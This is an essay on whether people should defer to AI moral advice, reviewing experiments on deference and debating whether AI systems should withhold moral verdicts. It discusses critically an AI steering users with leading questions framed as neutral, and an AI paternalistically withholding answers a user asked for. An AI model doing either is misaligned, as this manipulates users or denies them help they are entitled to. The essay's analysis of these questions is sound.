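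That recommendation is hard to reconcile with another part of the argument. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting a beginner veto the chess moves of Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest players in history. The beginner would only make Carlsen play worse. But a power to take back control is also a veto, and people who disliked the AIs' policy on wild animals could use it. People could use this power to undo good decisions, but without it they could not undo bad ones. A veto could still be worth having if it only blocked irreversible actions, since a mistaken veto would then usually cause a delay, while a correct one could prevent a permanent loss.

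Another reader commented on Forethought's site that whoever controls the AIs could make them wise and virtuous, wait until the AIs held power, and then alter them. Reliability does not solve this problem. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the essay supports only handovers to AIs that really are virtuous. That defends the goal of handing power to virtuous AIs, but people deciding whether to do so would also need to know that the AIs would stay virtuous.

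None of this requires anyone to adopt the AIs' moral beliefs. A person who loses a court case can obey the judgment and still think it wrong. Similarly, people could let AIs set policy on wild animals while still believing that wild animals do not matter. Conversely, Judith could believe everything the AI told her about her father and still insist on making the decision herself. The objections about understanding and character mainly concern beliefs, so they count for less against handing over decisions. Enoch's argument from risk directly supports handing them over.

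A handover also has drawbacks, however. The philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold hope that powerful machines will be better than people at acting morally, but worry that people who hand control to the machines would lose their autonomy and live in "a well-curated moral zoo". Susienka draws on John Dewey, who thought that people lose their sense of responsibility for a society when they feel that their contributions make no difference. If he was right, people might remain free to argue about wild animals after a handover but see little point in doing so. Berber asks whether humanity should give up exercising its moral agency if this would reduce evil in the world, and offers no definitive answer. A refusal would be hard to defend to the victims of the evil it allowed, though it would also be hard to call a world an unqualified success if nobody in it had any moral decisions left to make.

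### A person who answers for the decision

Some philosophers think certain decisions should stay with people however good the AI is. Susienka argues that when a judge sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for someone's life-saving treatment, the person affected is owed a decision by someone who appreciates what it means for their life. She calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision. If nobody bears it, she argues, the person does not receive the respect due to them as a human being, even if human experts would have reached the same verdict. She also thinks professionals who hand such decisions to AI diminish themselves, and that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases. She would let public debate settle which cases these are.

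Her objection that an AI judges people by statistics about others who resemble them is weak, because doctors and judges also learn from earlier cases, and a better AI might notice more of what was particular to someone's situation. She also holds that an AI cannot bear moral weight because it has no self-awareness and does not share human vulnerability, but it is disputed whether that rules out moral agency. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025), Semler argues that a being could act, have moral concepts and respond to moral reasons without being conscious.

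The case for human decisions does not depend on settling that dispute. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) supposes that developers have built genuine moral agents that reason reliably but have no experiences. Semler argues that, in decisions that involve relationships and some forms of responsibility, it would still matter whether a human or such an agent decided, even if the human judged no better, because humans feel emotions and can themselves be wronged.

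This argument is convincing when human and AI judges are about equally accurate, but less so when the AI is more accurate. If human judges wrongly convicted ten defendants in a hundred and an AI wrongly convicted five, keeping human judges would mean five more wrongful convictions for every hundred defendants. Many defendants would probably prefer the AI. The problem is smaller if people can waive their right to a human decision, as they can waive many other rights.

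It is also not enough for a person to sign whatever the AI produces. Susienka cites Karen Yeung's warning that people who supervise automated systems may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for decisions they hardly control. These supervisors are under pressure to agree with the system, especially if it is usually right and their employer bought it to save time. To answer for a decision, a person needs time to consider it and authority to reject it, and should be able to explain it to the people it affects.

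A person can defer to some extent and still answer for the decision. A minister can follow a scientific adviser and accept responsibility for having done so, and Enoch would be responsible for his vote even if he cast it on Alon's word. Judith likewise takes responsibility if she believes the AI, signs the papers and tells her father about the move herself, although the conversation will be difficult if he asks why and she does not know. If she let the AI arrange everything and her father learned of the move from an automated message, he might get the right outcome without anyone having faced him.

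## Do people defer to AI moral advice or weigh its reasons?

The objections to moral deference matter in practice only if people defer to AI systems. Agreement with an AI's advice is not enough to show deference, because people may find its reasons convincing rather than take its word. Landes and colleagues tried to distinguish the two in three experiments, reported in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. They recruited people in the UK online and gave them advice written by GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with newer models.

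### Three experiments on everyday dilemmas

The first experiment tested whether it matters who gives the advice. In it, 189 people read six dilemmas between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, someone agrees to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200, then finds they could get $300 online. After each dilemma, people read four sentences of advice and marked what should be done on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one). Some read only selfish advice, which in the laptop case was about what an extra $100 could buy. Others read only altruistic advice, about trust and keeping promises. Some thought ChatGPT had written the advice, and others thought it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy.

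Selfish advice led to answers about 13 points more selfish than altruistic advice did. Whether the advice was attributed to Shields or ChatGPT made no detectable difference to this gap, although people rated Shields as more reliable (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100). They also rated him as more trustworthy, but only when the advice was altruistic.

The second experiment tested whether an AI's past performance matters. First, 490 people answered either the laptop dilemma or one about a used car. They then asked their own questions of a system called AdviceAI, which was actually GPT-4o with special instructions. It gave some people useful answers and others absurd ones. For example, it recommended daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant to someone who asked about teammates who weren't pulling their weight. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useful version at 38 and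 the absurd one at −33. They then returned to their original dilemma, read sensible advice for one side that appeared to come from the same system, and answered again.

AdviceAI's influence was not noticeably weaker when its earlier advice had been absurd. The change from people's first answers to their second differed between selfish and altruistic advice by about 24 points when the earlier advice had been useful, and by about 29 points when it had been absurd. The difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance.

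The third experiment varied the reasons AdviceAI gave. All 663 participants interacted with the useful version, which then recommended the selfish option in the laptop or car dilemma. Some read the reasons from the first experiment. Others read a bare recommendation followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma, which kept the text about the same length. The rest read ridiculous reasons, for example that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

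On average, the recommendation without reasons made people's answers 6.9 points more selfish. Sensible reasons did not make it significantly more persuasive. Ridiculous reasons moved answers 6.9 points towards the altruistic option, a reversal the researchers had not predicted.

### Advice that "seems good enough"

Landes and colleagues infer by elimination that people checked each piece of advice for obvious faults and deferred to it if it seemed good enough. They compare this to glancing over an AI-drafted email just to make sure it won't backfire. If people had deferred to an adviser because they considered it an authority, a record of absurd answers should have weakened its influence, and if they had been weighing its reasons, they should have been moved more by advice with sensible reasons than by advice without any. Neither effect appeared, but ridiculous reasons did make people less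 receptive to the advice.

People's descriptions of their own thinking do not match this. They said the sensible reasons were better than none and made them rethink more, and they mostly rejected the idea that AdviceAI's recommendation was itself a reason to change their answer. If the inference is right, many of them were wrong about what had influenced them.

The inference relies on experiments that found no difference, which is good evidence of equality only if the experiments were precise enough to detect a difference that mattered. The three experiments vary a lot in precision. The results of the first are compatible with the effect of the advice differing by as much as 13 points between ChatGPT and Shields, which is as large as the effect itself. The first experiment therefore gives little support to the claim that human and AI advice are equally persuasive.

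The second experiment is more informative. Its results suggest that a record of absurd answers reduced the 24-point effect by at most about 5 points. However, the final, sensible piece of advice raised people's rating of the absurd system from −33 to about 1, so some of them may have thought it was now working properly.

The result about reasons matters most for the inference, but it is less precise than it looks. The published averages imply that advice with sensible reasons moved answers by about 10 points, compared with 7 for the bare recommendation. Allowing for chance, the reasons might have added nothing to the effect of the bare recommendation or doubled it.

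These reasons were not especially good either. The third experiment reused the selfish advice from the first, where readers rated its quality at 39 out of 100, compared with 79 for the altruistic advice. Better reasons might have had more effect. Reasons may also matter more to someone asked to give up $100 than to someone who is tempted by an extra $100 and needs only permission to take it. The third experiment did not test this because it included no altruistic advice.

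A bare recommendation can also change someone's answer without deference. The restated dilemma mentions both prices, and everyone knows why a person might prefer $300 to $200. Someone who reads the advice to sell for more might reconsider this reason and decide that she had given it too little weight. Her new answer would then rest on the money, not on AdviceAI's word, and written reasons would add little because she could supply them herself. A better test would use a dilemma in which most people would miss the adviser's best reason. Advice that included that reason should then be clearly more persuasive than advice without it, unless people were ignoring the reason.

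None of the experiments had a group that received no advice. The 13-point gap in the first could therefore have come from selfish advice, altruistic advice or both. In the other two, people answered before and after the advice, but nobody answered twice without any, so some of the change could have come from thinking again. Thinking again can't explain all of the change, since bare recommendations and ridiculous reasons moved people in opposite directions.

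The size of the effect may not be typical of everyday dilemmas. Landes and colleagues chose the laptop and car dilemmas for the later experiments because advice had worked on them in the first experiment. Among people who thought ChatGPT was advising them, the advice had a statistically significant effect on only three of the six dilemmas. The advice was only four sentences long, and people had not asked for it. A long conversation about a decision of their own might influence them more, and people in other countries might respond differently.

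Even if the inference is correct, most of this deference was partial. Landes and colleagues count someone as deferring if she gives considerable weight to another's word, even alongside her own reasons. People who read sensible reasons or none moved from an average of 25.3 to 16.9, still on the altruistic side. This looks more like Judith weighing the AI's verdict alongside her brother's opinion than like Gary following Google Morals, and pessimists object mainly to deference like Gary's.

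However, people like him can be missed in an average. In the second experiment, selfish advice shifted answers by 22 points on average, with a standard deviation of 27, which suggests that many people hardly changed their answers while some changed them a lot. Those who changed most may have deferred to AdviceAI entirely. To help identify people who did, the researchers could have used Fileva's test, telling people that AdviceAI had since changed its recommendation and seeing who changed their answer back.

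### Pushing a stranger off a bridge

A 2023 study by Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl had already found large effects with the more extreme trolley dilemma of whether to push a stranger off a bridge to save five people. They used answers that ChatGPT gave in December 2022, soon after its release, when it sometimes advised pushing the stranger and sometimes advised against it. Among people who read the advice to push him, 63% thought pushing him was right, compared with 25% of those who read the advice against it.

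In May 2023 they ran a further experiment to test whether ChatGPT's arguments explained its influence. They deleted the argument from some of the answers, leaving only the recommendation, and told some people that the advice came from a moral adviser instead of ChatGPT. The analysis covered 1,269 people who correctly remembered who advised them and what the advice was. The table gives the percentage of people in each group who thought it right to push the stranger. The final version appeared in 2026 as *Justification optional*.

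| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push him | Advised not to push him |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a large difference, but neither the source nor the argument had a statistically significant effect. This supports Landes and colleagues' finding about reasons for advice in both directions. It is weaker evidence about ordinary decisions, because most people have more experience of keeping promises to relatives than of sacrificing strangers. The advice is also out of date, because by the time the researchers wrote up the experiment, ChatGPT reliably recognised the trolley dilemma and no longer took a side.

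In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, an earlier version of the paper, Krügel and his colleagues suggest that people follow advice because it is an easy way out of an unpleasant choice, and justify doing so afterwards. Among people who followed advice that included an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated its plausibility 4.31 on a scale from 0 to 6, while those who thought the same advice came from a moral adviser rated it 3.79. The researchers think that people who followed ChatGPT made up for its lack of moral authority by persuading themselves that its advice was convincing.

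That is possible, but comparing only the people who followed the advice can mislead. Someone who thinks ChatGPT has no moral authority might follow its advice only if she already finds it plausible. The people who followed ChatGPT's advice would then give higher plausibility ratings even if nobody had invented a justification afterwards.

The 2023 study also asked people whether the advice had influenced them, and 80% said it had not, according to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?* Many of them could have been right. If equal numbers read each kind of advice, ChatGPT could have produced the gap between 63% and 25% by changing the answers of only 19% of people, and the other 81% would have given the same answer without it.

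Better evidence comes from what people said they would have decided without the advice. The researchers told the University of Southern Denmark that these answers still differed depending on which advice people had read. The two groups should have given much the same answers if everyone had correctly discounted the advice, so some people evidently underestimated how much it had influenced them.

In a doctoral dissertation, Wolff also found that AI advice influenced moral decisions about as much as human advice did, across nine sacrificial dilemmas of varying difficulty. This advice came with an explanation, whereas the Krügel experiment gave only recommendations.

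### Trust in AI moral advisors

People say they distrust AI moral advice, even though it influences them. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four experiments on this, with 2,604 people in total. In one, 1,008 people in the UK considered dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from discovering a group hiding in a cellar. After giving their own view, they read advice from either a human expert or an AI system. Some of the advice was utilitarian and appealed to the greater good, while the rest said that killing is simply wrong.

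People trusted the AI less than the human even when both gave the same advice. They were less willing to rely on the AI on other issues, and would have blamed someone more for following its advice. People who agreed with the AI's advice were also less confident that they would agree with it next time than people who agreed with the human's, apparently because they saw good advice from an AI as more of a fluke.

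Utilitarian advisers lost further trust when they recommended killing someone as a means of saving others. This was partly because people disagreed with them, but the effect remained after Myers and Everett allowed for that. Another experiment, with 1,030 people, included dilemmas about helping. In one, a woman had to choose between a week of building houses for people in need and a week with her mother, who was lonely and housebound after an operation. People again trusted utilitarian advisers less, but in these dilemmas their disagreement with the advice accounted for the lower trust.

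People also expected AI systems to be utilitarian, and were more surprised when they weren't. The second experiment suggests that people don't object to utilitarian AI in particular. Once Myers and Everett adjusted for disagreement, recommending a killing reduced trust in human advisers more than in AI ones. One explanation is that people already expected such advice from a machine, so it lowered their opinion of it less.

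Myers and Everett did not ask people to judge the dilemmas again after reading the advice, so their experiments don't show whether distrust protects anyone from being influenced. People rated the absurd version of AdviceAI as much less trustworthy than the useful one, yet its sensible advice influenced them just as much, which suggests that distrust may not protect them. Distrust could still stop people from asking for moral advice. But Judith might ask an AI only about care-home fees and be influenced by a sentence at the end of its answer saying that she has nothing to feel guilty about.

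### Do lay people share philosophers' suspicion?

Andow's survey suggests that ordinary people share some of philosophers' suspicion of moral testimony. Their suspicion does not seem to come from doubt that there are moral truths, although that would be an easy explanation for philosophers who have such doubts. Andow asked people about a disagreement over whether it is all right to hit others just because you feel like it. They were more inclined to think that one side was right about this than about whether the Empire State Building is large. As Andow notes, the hitting example is unusually clear-cut, so people might be less confident that there is a right answer about eating meat.

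Andow's results are also awkward for pessimists like Hills, whose objection is about understanding rather than knowledge. On the whole, participants denied that a friend's word gave moral knowledge at all. But they may not have been distinguishing knowledge from understanding, and Andow did not ask about understanding separately.

Lay disapproval of moral deference is also fairly mild. Participants in Brick's larger study rated their feelings about Eleanor on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral. The ratings averaged 4.11 when she took her friend's word that eating meat is wrong and 4.81 when she thought it through. People liked her less for deferring but, on average, did not dislike her. Participants who thought eating meat was wrong were more likely to say that Eleanor was being true to herself, so some of the apparent reaction to deference may have been a reaction to vegetarianism.

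Neither Andow nor Brick asked about AI. None of these studies both asked people what they thought of deference and measured how they responded to advice, so it is also unclear whether people who disapprove of Eleanor's deference would be less likely to defer themselves. Studying the same people in both ways would show whether suspicion of deference affects their behaviour or is mainly a standard they apply to others.

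### Do the effects last?

Landes and colleagues measured people's answers straight after the advice, and they suspect that the changes may be short-lived. In persuasion research, changes of mind tend to fade sooner when people respond to a superficial cue, such as someone's recommendation, than when they think about the arguments. The evidence of lasting change is better when people discuss factual claims. Landes and colleagues cite a study in which short conversations with ChatGPT reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

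Studies of attitudes to contested policies give mixed results. In *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a University of Waterloo study, people discussed free trade or legal kidney markets with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that used utilitarian, deontological, emotional or narrative arguments. The study measured their attitudes immediately afterwards and one, seven and eighteen weeks later. All four kinds of argument changed attitudes at first, and most of the changes lasted a week, but only the narrative arguments remained effective.

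Two studies from April 2026 looked for lasting changes in moral judgement. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects that were still present 14 to 16 days later. It began with 53 people, of whom 47 returned for the follow-up, and their average age was about 23. The effects lasted too long to be a momentary reaction, but such a small, young group is a weak basis for conclusions about people in general.

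*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) concludes that language models with a built-in moral outlook change people's moral views. In the study, 124 people judged a set of dilemmas on three occasions. They first answered alone. A week later, some of them discussed 20 dilemmas with a model that had a particular moral outlook built in, and everyone answered again two weeks after that. The study estimated separately how far people leaned towards following moral rules and towards producing the best results. The first round of answers is useful because it shows people's views before the model could influence them.

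Neither study measured whether people had become better or worse at moral reasoning. Someone who leans more towards utilitarian answers after talking to an AI may have understood a good argument, or may only have picked up a habit of giving such answers. To find out which, researchers would have to ask people to explain their new judgements and apply them to cases they had not discussed with the AI.

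Moral deskilling, the loss of moral skills through lack of practice, would take longer to detect. Researchers could randomly assign people to spend a year with or without AI advice on their own moral problems, and then test both groups without AI. The tests would need to cover whether people notice moral problems, such as the locked door at the care home, as well as how they answer questions about them. None of the experiments described here lasted more than a few months or tested for this, so they don't show whether regular use of AI advice weakens people's moral skills or strengthens them through more practice.

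## Should an AI withhold its moral views?

Developers have to decide how their systems will answer people like Judith before anyone has run a year-long trial of moral advice. They could train an AI to tell her whether the move would be wrong, or train it to keep its verdict back and help her think. The case for keeping it back has four premises:

1. People who get a verdict from an AI tend to adopt it.
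2. Adopting it costs them moral understanding or moral skill.
3. If the AI withholds the verdict, they think the question through instead.
4. What they gain by thinking outweighs the mistakes that the verdict would have prevented.

If all four are true, an AI should withhold its verdicts even when they are right.

Experiments partly support the claim that people adopt an AI's verdicts. A few sentences of advice on everyday dilemmas shifted the average answer, but many people probably hardly changed theirs. It is unclear how often people ask for a verdict. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude from a single week, in which only about one US conversation in 10,000 included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked questions that could help them decide, such as where a candidate stood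 on an issue. Voting may be a poor guide to cases like Judith's, though, because most voters regard their vote as their own business, while she would gladly hand her problem to someone else.

The harm to Judith's understanding is easy to exaggerate, since she had none to lose when she asked, though the AI's verdict may have stopped her from looking further. Losing moral skill would be more serious because it would also affect decisions she never mentioned to the AI.

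### Moral deskilling

The philosopher Shannon Vallor named the worry about skill "moral deskilling". As Landes and colleagues present her argument, acting well takes close attention to what matters in a particular situation, which people learn through frequent practice under the right conditions. If a machine solves their moral problems, they get less practice, and the motivation, thought and feeling that moral action needs gradually weaken. Someone could do the right thing every time with an AI's help and still become less competent than before.

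When people lose a skill to technology, they often gain a better one. A driver who can no longer read a map may have become very good at using her phone. Landes and colleagues follow Vallor in thinking that moral skills are different, because they are valuable in themselves and not just for what they achieve. No improvement in cooking or driving would make up for losing moral skills. Vallor writes that people would be "diminished as creatures" if they could not act justly or compassionately without a device.

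Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* uses Adam Smith's moral psychology to describe the practice people miss when they ask ChatGPT what to do. Smith thought that people judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. Doing this repeatedly forms a habit that guides them in new situations. The author considers how to answer a young son who asks why he can't take a toy from a friend who has two. An AI could explain fairness better, but the author thinks a parent's fumbling attempt teaches both parent and child something. Judith would get similar practice by picturing how the move would look to her father, sitting in his kitchen.

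The argument is much stronger than the evidence for it. Landes and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Dahmani and Bohbot, who found that habitual GPS use harms people's spatial memory when they have to find their own way. The study shows that a skill can fade when a device takes over, but a driver with GPS lets the device choose nearly every turn. Judith makes dozens of small moral decisions a day that she would never type into her phone, such as whether to correct her father when he calls her by her mother's name, and these keep her in practice. But moral deskilling could be worse than losing one's sense of direction because it may be harder to detect. A person whose moral perception has dulled may not notice, since noticing takes the same skill, whereas a driver finds out when her phone dies.

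Much also depends on what people would do without the AI. The verdict deprived Judith of practice if she would otherwise have weighed her father's wish against his safety herself, but not if she would have put off the decision until he left the gas on again. Deskilling is therefore a reasonable fear about someone like Gary, who looks up everything. For someone who consults an AI now and then, the GPS study doesn't show how large the effect would be, if there is one.

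### What people do without a verdict

Withholding a verdict helps only if people then think for themselves. Judith might do that, or she might ask another chatbot, search a forum for carers, or let the care home's deadline pass without deciding. Landes and colleagues want advisors that make people reflect, but they admit that moral thinking is tiring and that having one's inconsistencies pointed out can be infuriating. They also note that people expect AI assistants to make their choices easier.

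People may ignore an AI that seems evasive. In one example, Sonja laughs when Rahij makes his usual joke about whether she ran the right statistical tests. But when Billy, who has extensive training in statistics, asks her the same question, she has good reason to check. An AI that only asks questions needs the kind of credibility Billy has. That would be hard to earn if it never gave a moral verdict, because Judith would have nothing to compare with her own settled views and so could not learn whether its judgment was good.

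Researchers could test the claim with people who face real dilemmas, randomly giving some a verdict and others only questions. A month later, they would ask everyone to explain their decisions and judge some new cases. They would also need to record how many people in the questions-only group got a verdict elsewhere.

Withholding a moral view can also mislead. Suppose Judith asked whether she could lock her father in his bedroom all day while she was at work, and the AI replied that thoughtful people disagree about such things. She would think this was an open question. The case for withholding is therefore much weaker for questions with clear answers, including some of those where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

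### The price of withholding

Suppose a thousand people ask an AI about cases like Judith's. On their own they would be right 75% of the time, while the AI is right 90% of the time. If the AI states its verdict, 200 people adopt it and the other 800 still decide for themselves. The 200 then make about 20 mistakes.

Now suppose the AI withholds its verdict. Half of the 200 think hard about the question, which raises their accuracy to 80%, and the other half go with their first reaction. The first group makes about 20 mistakes and the second about 25, for a total of 45. Withholding has led a hundred people to reflect who otherwise would not have, but it has also led to 25 extra mistakes, or one for every four people who reflect. That might be acceptable if the mistakes are about what to say to a neighbour, but probably not if they are about old people in danger.

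If 400 people would have adopted the verdict instead of 200, withholding it would lead to twice as many extra mistakes and twice as much extra reflection, so the ratio between them would stay the same. Evidence that people readily defer to AI is therefore not by itself evidence that AI should withhold its views. How many people would think for themselves instead, and how much better the AI judges than they do, matter more. If the AI were right only 75% of the time, the 200 who adopted its verdict would make 50 mistakes, and withholding would prevent five of them. Withholding is clearly the better policy for an AI that judges no better than its users.

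The first objection to a better AI withholding its moral views is that Judith's father would suffer the consequences of most of her mistakes. This applies Enoch's argument from risk to the adviser, since a developer who withholds a reliable answer leaves other people exposed to mistakes that it could have prevented. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that current models already give far more reasonable answers to high-stakes questions than most people would, and complains of the "sanitization" that keeps them from giving real opinions. Nobody has shown that the models' answers to hard moral questions are usually right, but if they are, withholding them could waste a lot of good advice.

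Withholding also overrides a choice Judith has made. She is an adult who asked a plain question, perhaps after weeks of thought. A developer that makes its system decline because thinking would be good for her is being paternalistic, if only mildly. A pessimist could reply that nobody is stopping her from doing anything, and that friends often decline to say what they think. But friends usually decline for reasons of their own, such as not wanting to come between Judith and her brother.

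She may then turn to a worse source. Suppose the hundred people who didn't think had instead asked an online forum that is right 60% of the time. They would make about 40 mistakes instead of 25, and withholding would cause 40 extra mistakes in total. Nor would it have made those people more independent, since they would have deferred to the forum.

### Scale and habit

A pessimist can answer that this arithmetic covers only one question at a time. Ruth influences one family when she tells Judith what she thinks, but a popular AI influences everyone who asks it. Its mistakes therefore push all of them in the same direction, and they may come to rely on it for years.

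The habit of relying on the AI could matter more than any of the figures above. Suppose that for every moral question a person asks the AI, she settles fifty others without it. Adopting the AI's verdict raises her chance of being right on that question from 75% to 90%, which prevents 0.15 mistakes on average. If relying on the AI lowers her accuracy on the other fifty by just 0.3 percentage points, she makes 0.15 more mistakes on those, which cancels the benefit. Researchers would need more than 300,000 independent answers from each of two groups to detect such a small decline reliably, so an AI could do its users more harm than good without any ordinary study detecting it.

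This is a serious argument, though it is weaker if the fifty questions are mostly trivial, as everyday ones tend to be. The same reasoning could also favor consulting an AI. If reading its reasons made people 0.3 percentage points more accurate on everything else, the benefit of consulting it would double. The argument therefore supports building systems that leave people better at judging for themselves, and withholding moral views is one of several ways to attempt that.

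### Five ways to answer Judith

Philosophers have proposed many kinds of artificial moral advisor. Galatolo and colleagues place them on a spectrum between "exhaustive" designs, which make moral judgements for people, and "auxiliary" ones, which help people make their own. The table shows how five designs might answer Judith's question.

| Design | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Verdict only | "No, it would not be wrong to move him." |
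| Verdict with reasons | "No. He is in real danger at home, and he made his request while he could still look after himself. He dreaded being left among strangers, and with a home ten minutes from your flat, he need not be." |
| Reasons on several sides, no verdict | "The gas and the wandering count in favour of moving him, and so does your exhaustion. What he asked of you counts against it. People who love their parents weigh these things differently." |
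| Socratic questions | "What was he afraid of when he asked you for this? You took his car keys although he begged to keep driving. Is this different? What would have to be true for you to keep him at home?" |
| Reasons first, verdict on request | "Two things seem to matter most: how much danger he is in, and what exactly he was afraid of. Which way do you lean? I can also tell you which way I would come down, now or later." |

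The bare verdict is quick, but it gives Judith nothing to say to her brother and no way to notice that the AI has missed something. Adding reasons solves both problems if she reads them. In experiments, adding reasons made a recommendation little or no more persuasive. Judith might therefore believe the longer answer just as uncritically as the short one, but she would still have the reasons on her phone when her brother called.

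The list of reasons without a verdict may help her least, because she already knew the reasons and wanted help weighing them, even though it looks the most respectful of her independence.

Lara and Deckers proposed the Socratic design in 2020. Their assistant would supply relevant facts, ask users what they mean by vague words, point out contradictions and signs of bias, and suggest how to carry out their decisions. Many of its questions would be blunt, such as "Is this your last reason?" Landes and colleagues favour this design because users do the reasoning themselves and get better at it. The question about the car keys shows how it can work. If Judith thinks she was right to take them, she has to find a relevant difference between driving and living at home, or accept that her father's safety can sometimes outweigh what he wants.

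Galatolo and colleagues object that Lara and Deckers don't specify what patterns of reasoning the assistant should follow. Without this, it is hard to tell a useful question from a merely persistent one, and almost any belief becomes hard to defend if someone asks "why?" often enough. Galatolo and colleagues also think that an advisor must be able to justify its verdicts, because people improve by seeing sound moral reasoning. An assistant that only asked questions would leave this out.

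iSAGE, a related proposal, is a language model that learns a user's ethical outlook from her past decisions and shows her how her values have changed. It might have reminded Judith of the car keys without being asked. Galatolo and colleagues warn that an advisor that takes its moral principles from the user could become an echo chamber. Judith's past decisions would not reveal a consideration she had always overlooked.

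If the AI gives its reasons first and its verdict on request, Judith can reach her own view and then check it against the AI's. If she asks for the verdict at once, she gets much the same answer as if the AI had given both together, only a few seconds later. This works only if the AI openly offers to give its verdict. If people had to ask three times or guess the right wording, most would never get the verdict, and the AI would in effect be withholding it.

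### Steering without stating a view

An AI can influence Judith's conclusion without giving a verdict. It could ask how she would feel if her father died in a fire that she might have prevented, or if he spent his last year frightened and begging to go home. Either question would push her in a particular direction without stating what she should do. Landes and colleagues give a milder example, the question "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?", which suggests that the pizza is the better choice.

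Galatolo and colleagues set out a three-stage process for a moral assistant. The system picks out which actions count as responses to the person's problem, predicts the likely consequences of each, and works out what abstract values such as loyalty require in the circumstances. Judith's AI could steer her at any of these stages. If it discusses only the home and her own flat, she may not think of a night carer or a two-week trial stay. If it predicts falls and fires but not loneliness, the home will look better. If it treats loyalty as a matter of keeping her father safe, his old wish will count for little.

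Developers cannot avoid this by having the AI give three reasons on each side. Equal numbers suggest that the sides are about equally strong, which would be absurd if the question were whether to lock him in his bedroom. Any reply of reasonable length leaves out some considerations, and something has to determine which ones. So an AI that withholds its verdict may still influence people in a way that is harder to see.

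Judith can allow for bias in a verdict, as she would with Ruth's opinion if she knew that Ruth had put her own mother in a home and never regretted it, but she can't do this with questions that seem neutral. If leading questions brought her to a belief, she would take it for her own. Fileva's test for deference wouldn't reveal the AI's influence either, because the belief wouldn't rest on any answer that the AI could change.

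This raises a problem of candour. Suppose the AI would, nine times out of ten, call the move permissible if someone insisted on a one-word reply. If it tells Judith that it has no view, it misleads her about something that affects how she should read its questions. It would be more honest to say that it leans one way but would rather hear her thoughts first. She may then start guessing which way it leans, so candour conflicts with keeping her judgment independent, and a developer can't fully achieve both.

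Some partial remedies are easy. The AI could say what it has left out, or offer the questions that someone on the other side would ask. Judith could also request these herself. Outside researchers could check for steering by giving many people the same dilemma and comparing their conclusions with the verdict the AI would have given. If people who only answered questions agreed with that verdict as often as people who read it, there would be as much reason to be suspicious of the questions as of the verdict. Wide use causes a further problem, because people who all get the same questions will tend to overlook the same considerations.

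### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic writes that it wants Claude to be exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful and caring about the world. Anthropic uses the constitution in training and calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude, but warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

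According to an independent guide, also called *Claude's Constitution*, the constitution's standard of honesty requires Claude to be non-manipulative and free of "epistemic cowardice", which usually means giving vague or noncommittal answers to avoid controversy. On that reading, Claude should not tell Judith that it's complicated just to escape the question, though it could arguably still decline openly or ask her something first. The rule against manipulation would count against asking her leading questions presented as neutral.

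OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it has organised the document around five values, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), promised in its "red-line" principles that the company would not allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the October revision left the red-line principles unchanged.

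Mowshowitz also quotes a passage close to Judith's situation, in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model would replace the person's judgement with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that she might regret it and help her reflect. But it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

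The passage supports giving Judith things to think about. It also counts against withholding a verdict she has asked for, since an AI that did so for her own good would be acting on a guess about what she would want on reflection. It doesn't say whether the AI should have a moral verdict to give her. In an earlier post about the Model Spec, OpenAI encouraged thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions, as long as they don't promote a particular agenda. A model could follow all of this guidance whether it answered Judith or declined to. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, and so don't show the model what to do in hard cases.

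### Matching the design to the case

Optimists should prefer a verdict with reasons to a verdict alone. Reading the reasons would take Judith a minute and might prompt her to mention how content her father is in his kitchen, which could change the answer. Sliwa thinks that reflecting after unwelcome advice gives people a chance to explain it away, so she might want the verdict to come first and be clear. Enoch should also want the AI to say how confident it is, because his argument depends on how much better its judgment is than Judith's.

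Pessimists have less reason than it may seem to insist that the AI withhold its moral views. Hills objects to trusting a verdict instead of using one's own understanding, but Judith could form her own view and then hear the AI's without doing that. An AI that asked Socratic questions would suit Hills, as would one that gave its reasons first and its verdict only on request. Fileva should want the AI to ask for Judith's view before offering anything, so that Judith's judgement remains her own contribution to the community's thinking. Howell might prefer that the AI ask Judith what she feels and why, since he worries that a belief she adopts by deference will stay cut off from the rest of her character.

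When there is no deadline and the stakes are modest, both sides could probably accept an AI that gives reasons first and a verdict when asked. They would still disagree about the default. An optimist would have the AI offer its verdict in its first reply, and a pessimist would have it wait until Judith had shared some of her own thinking.

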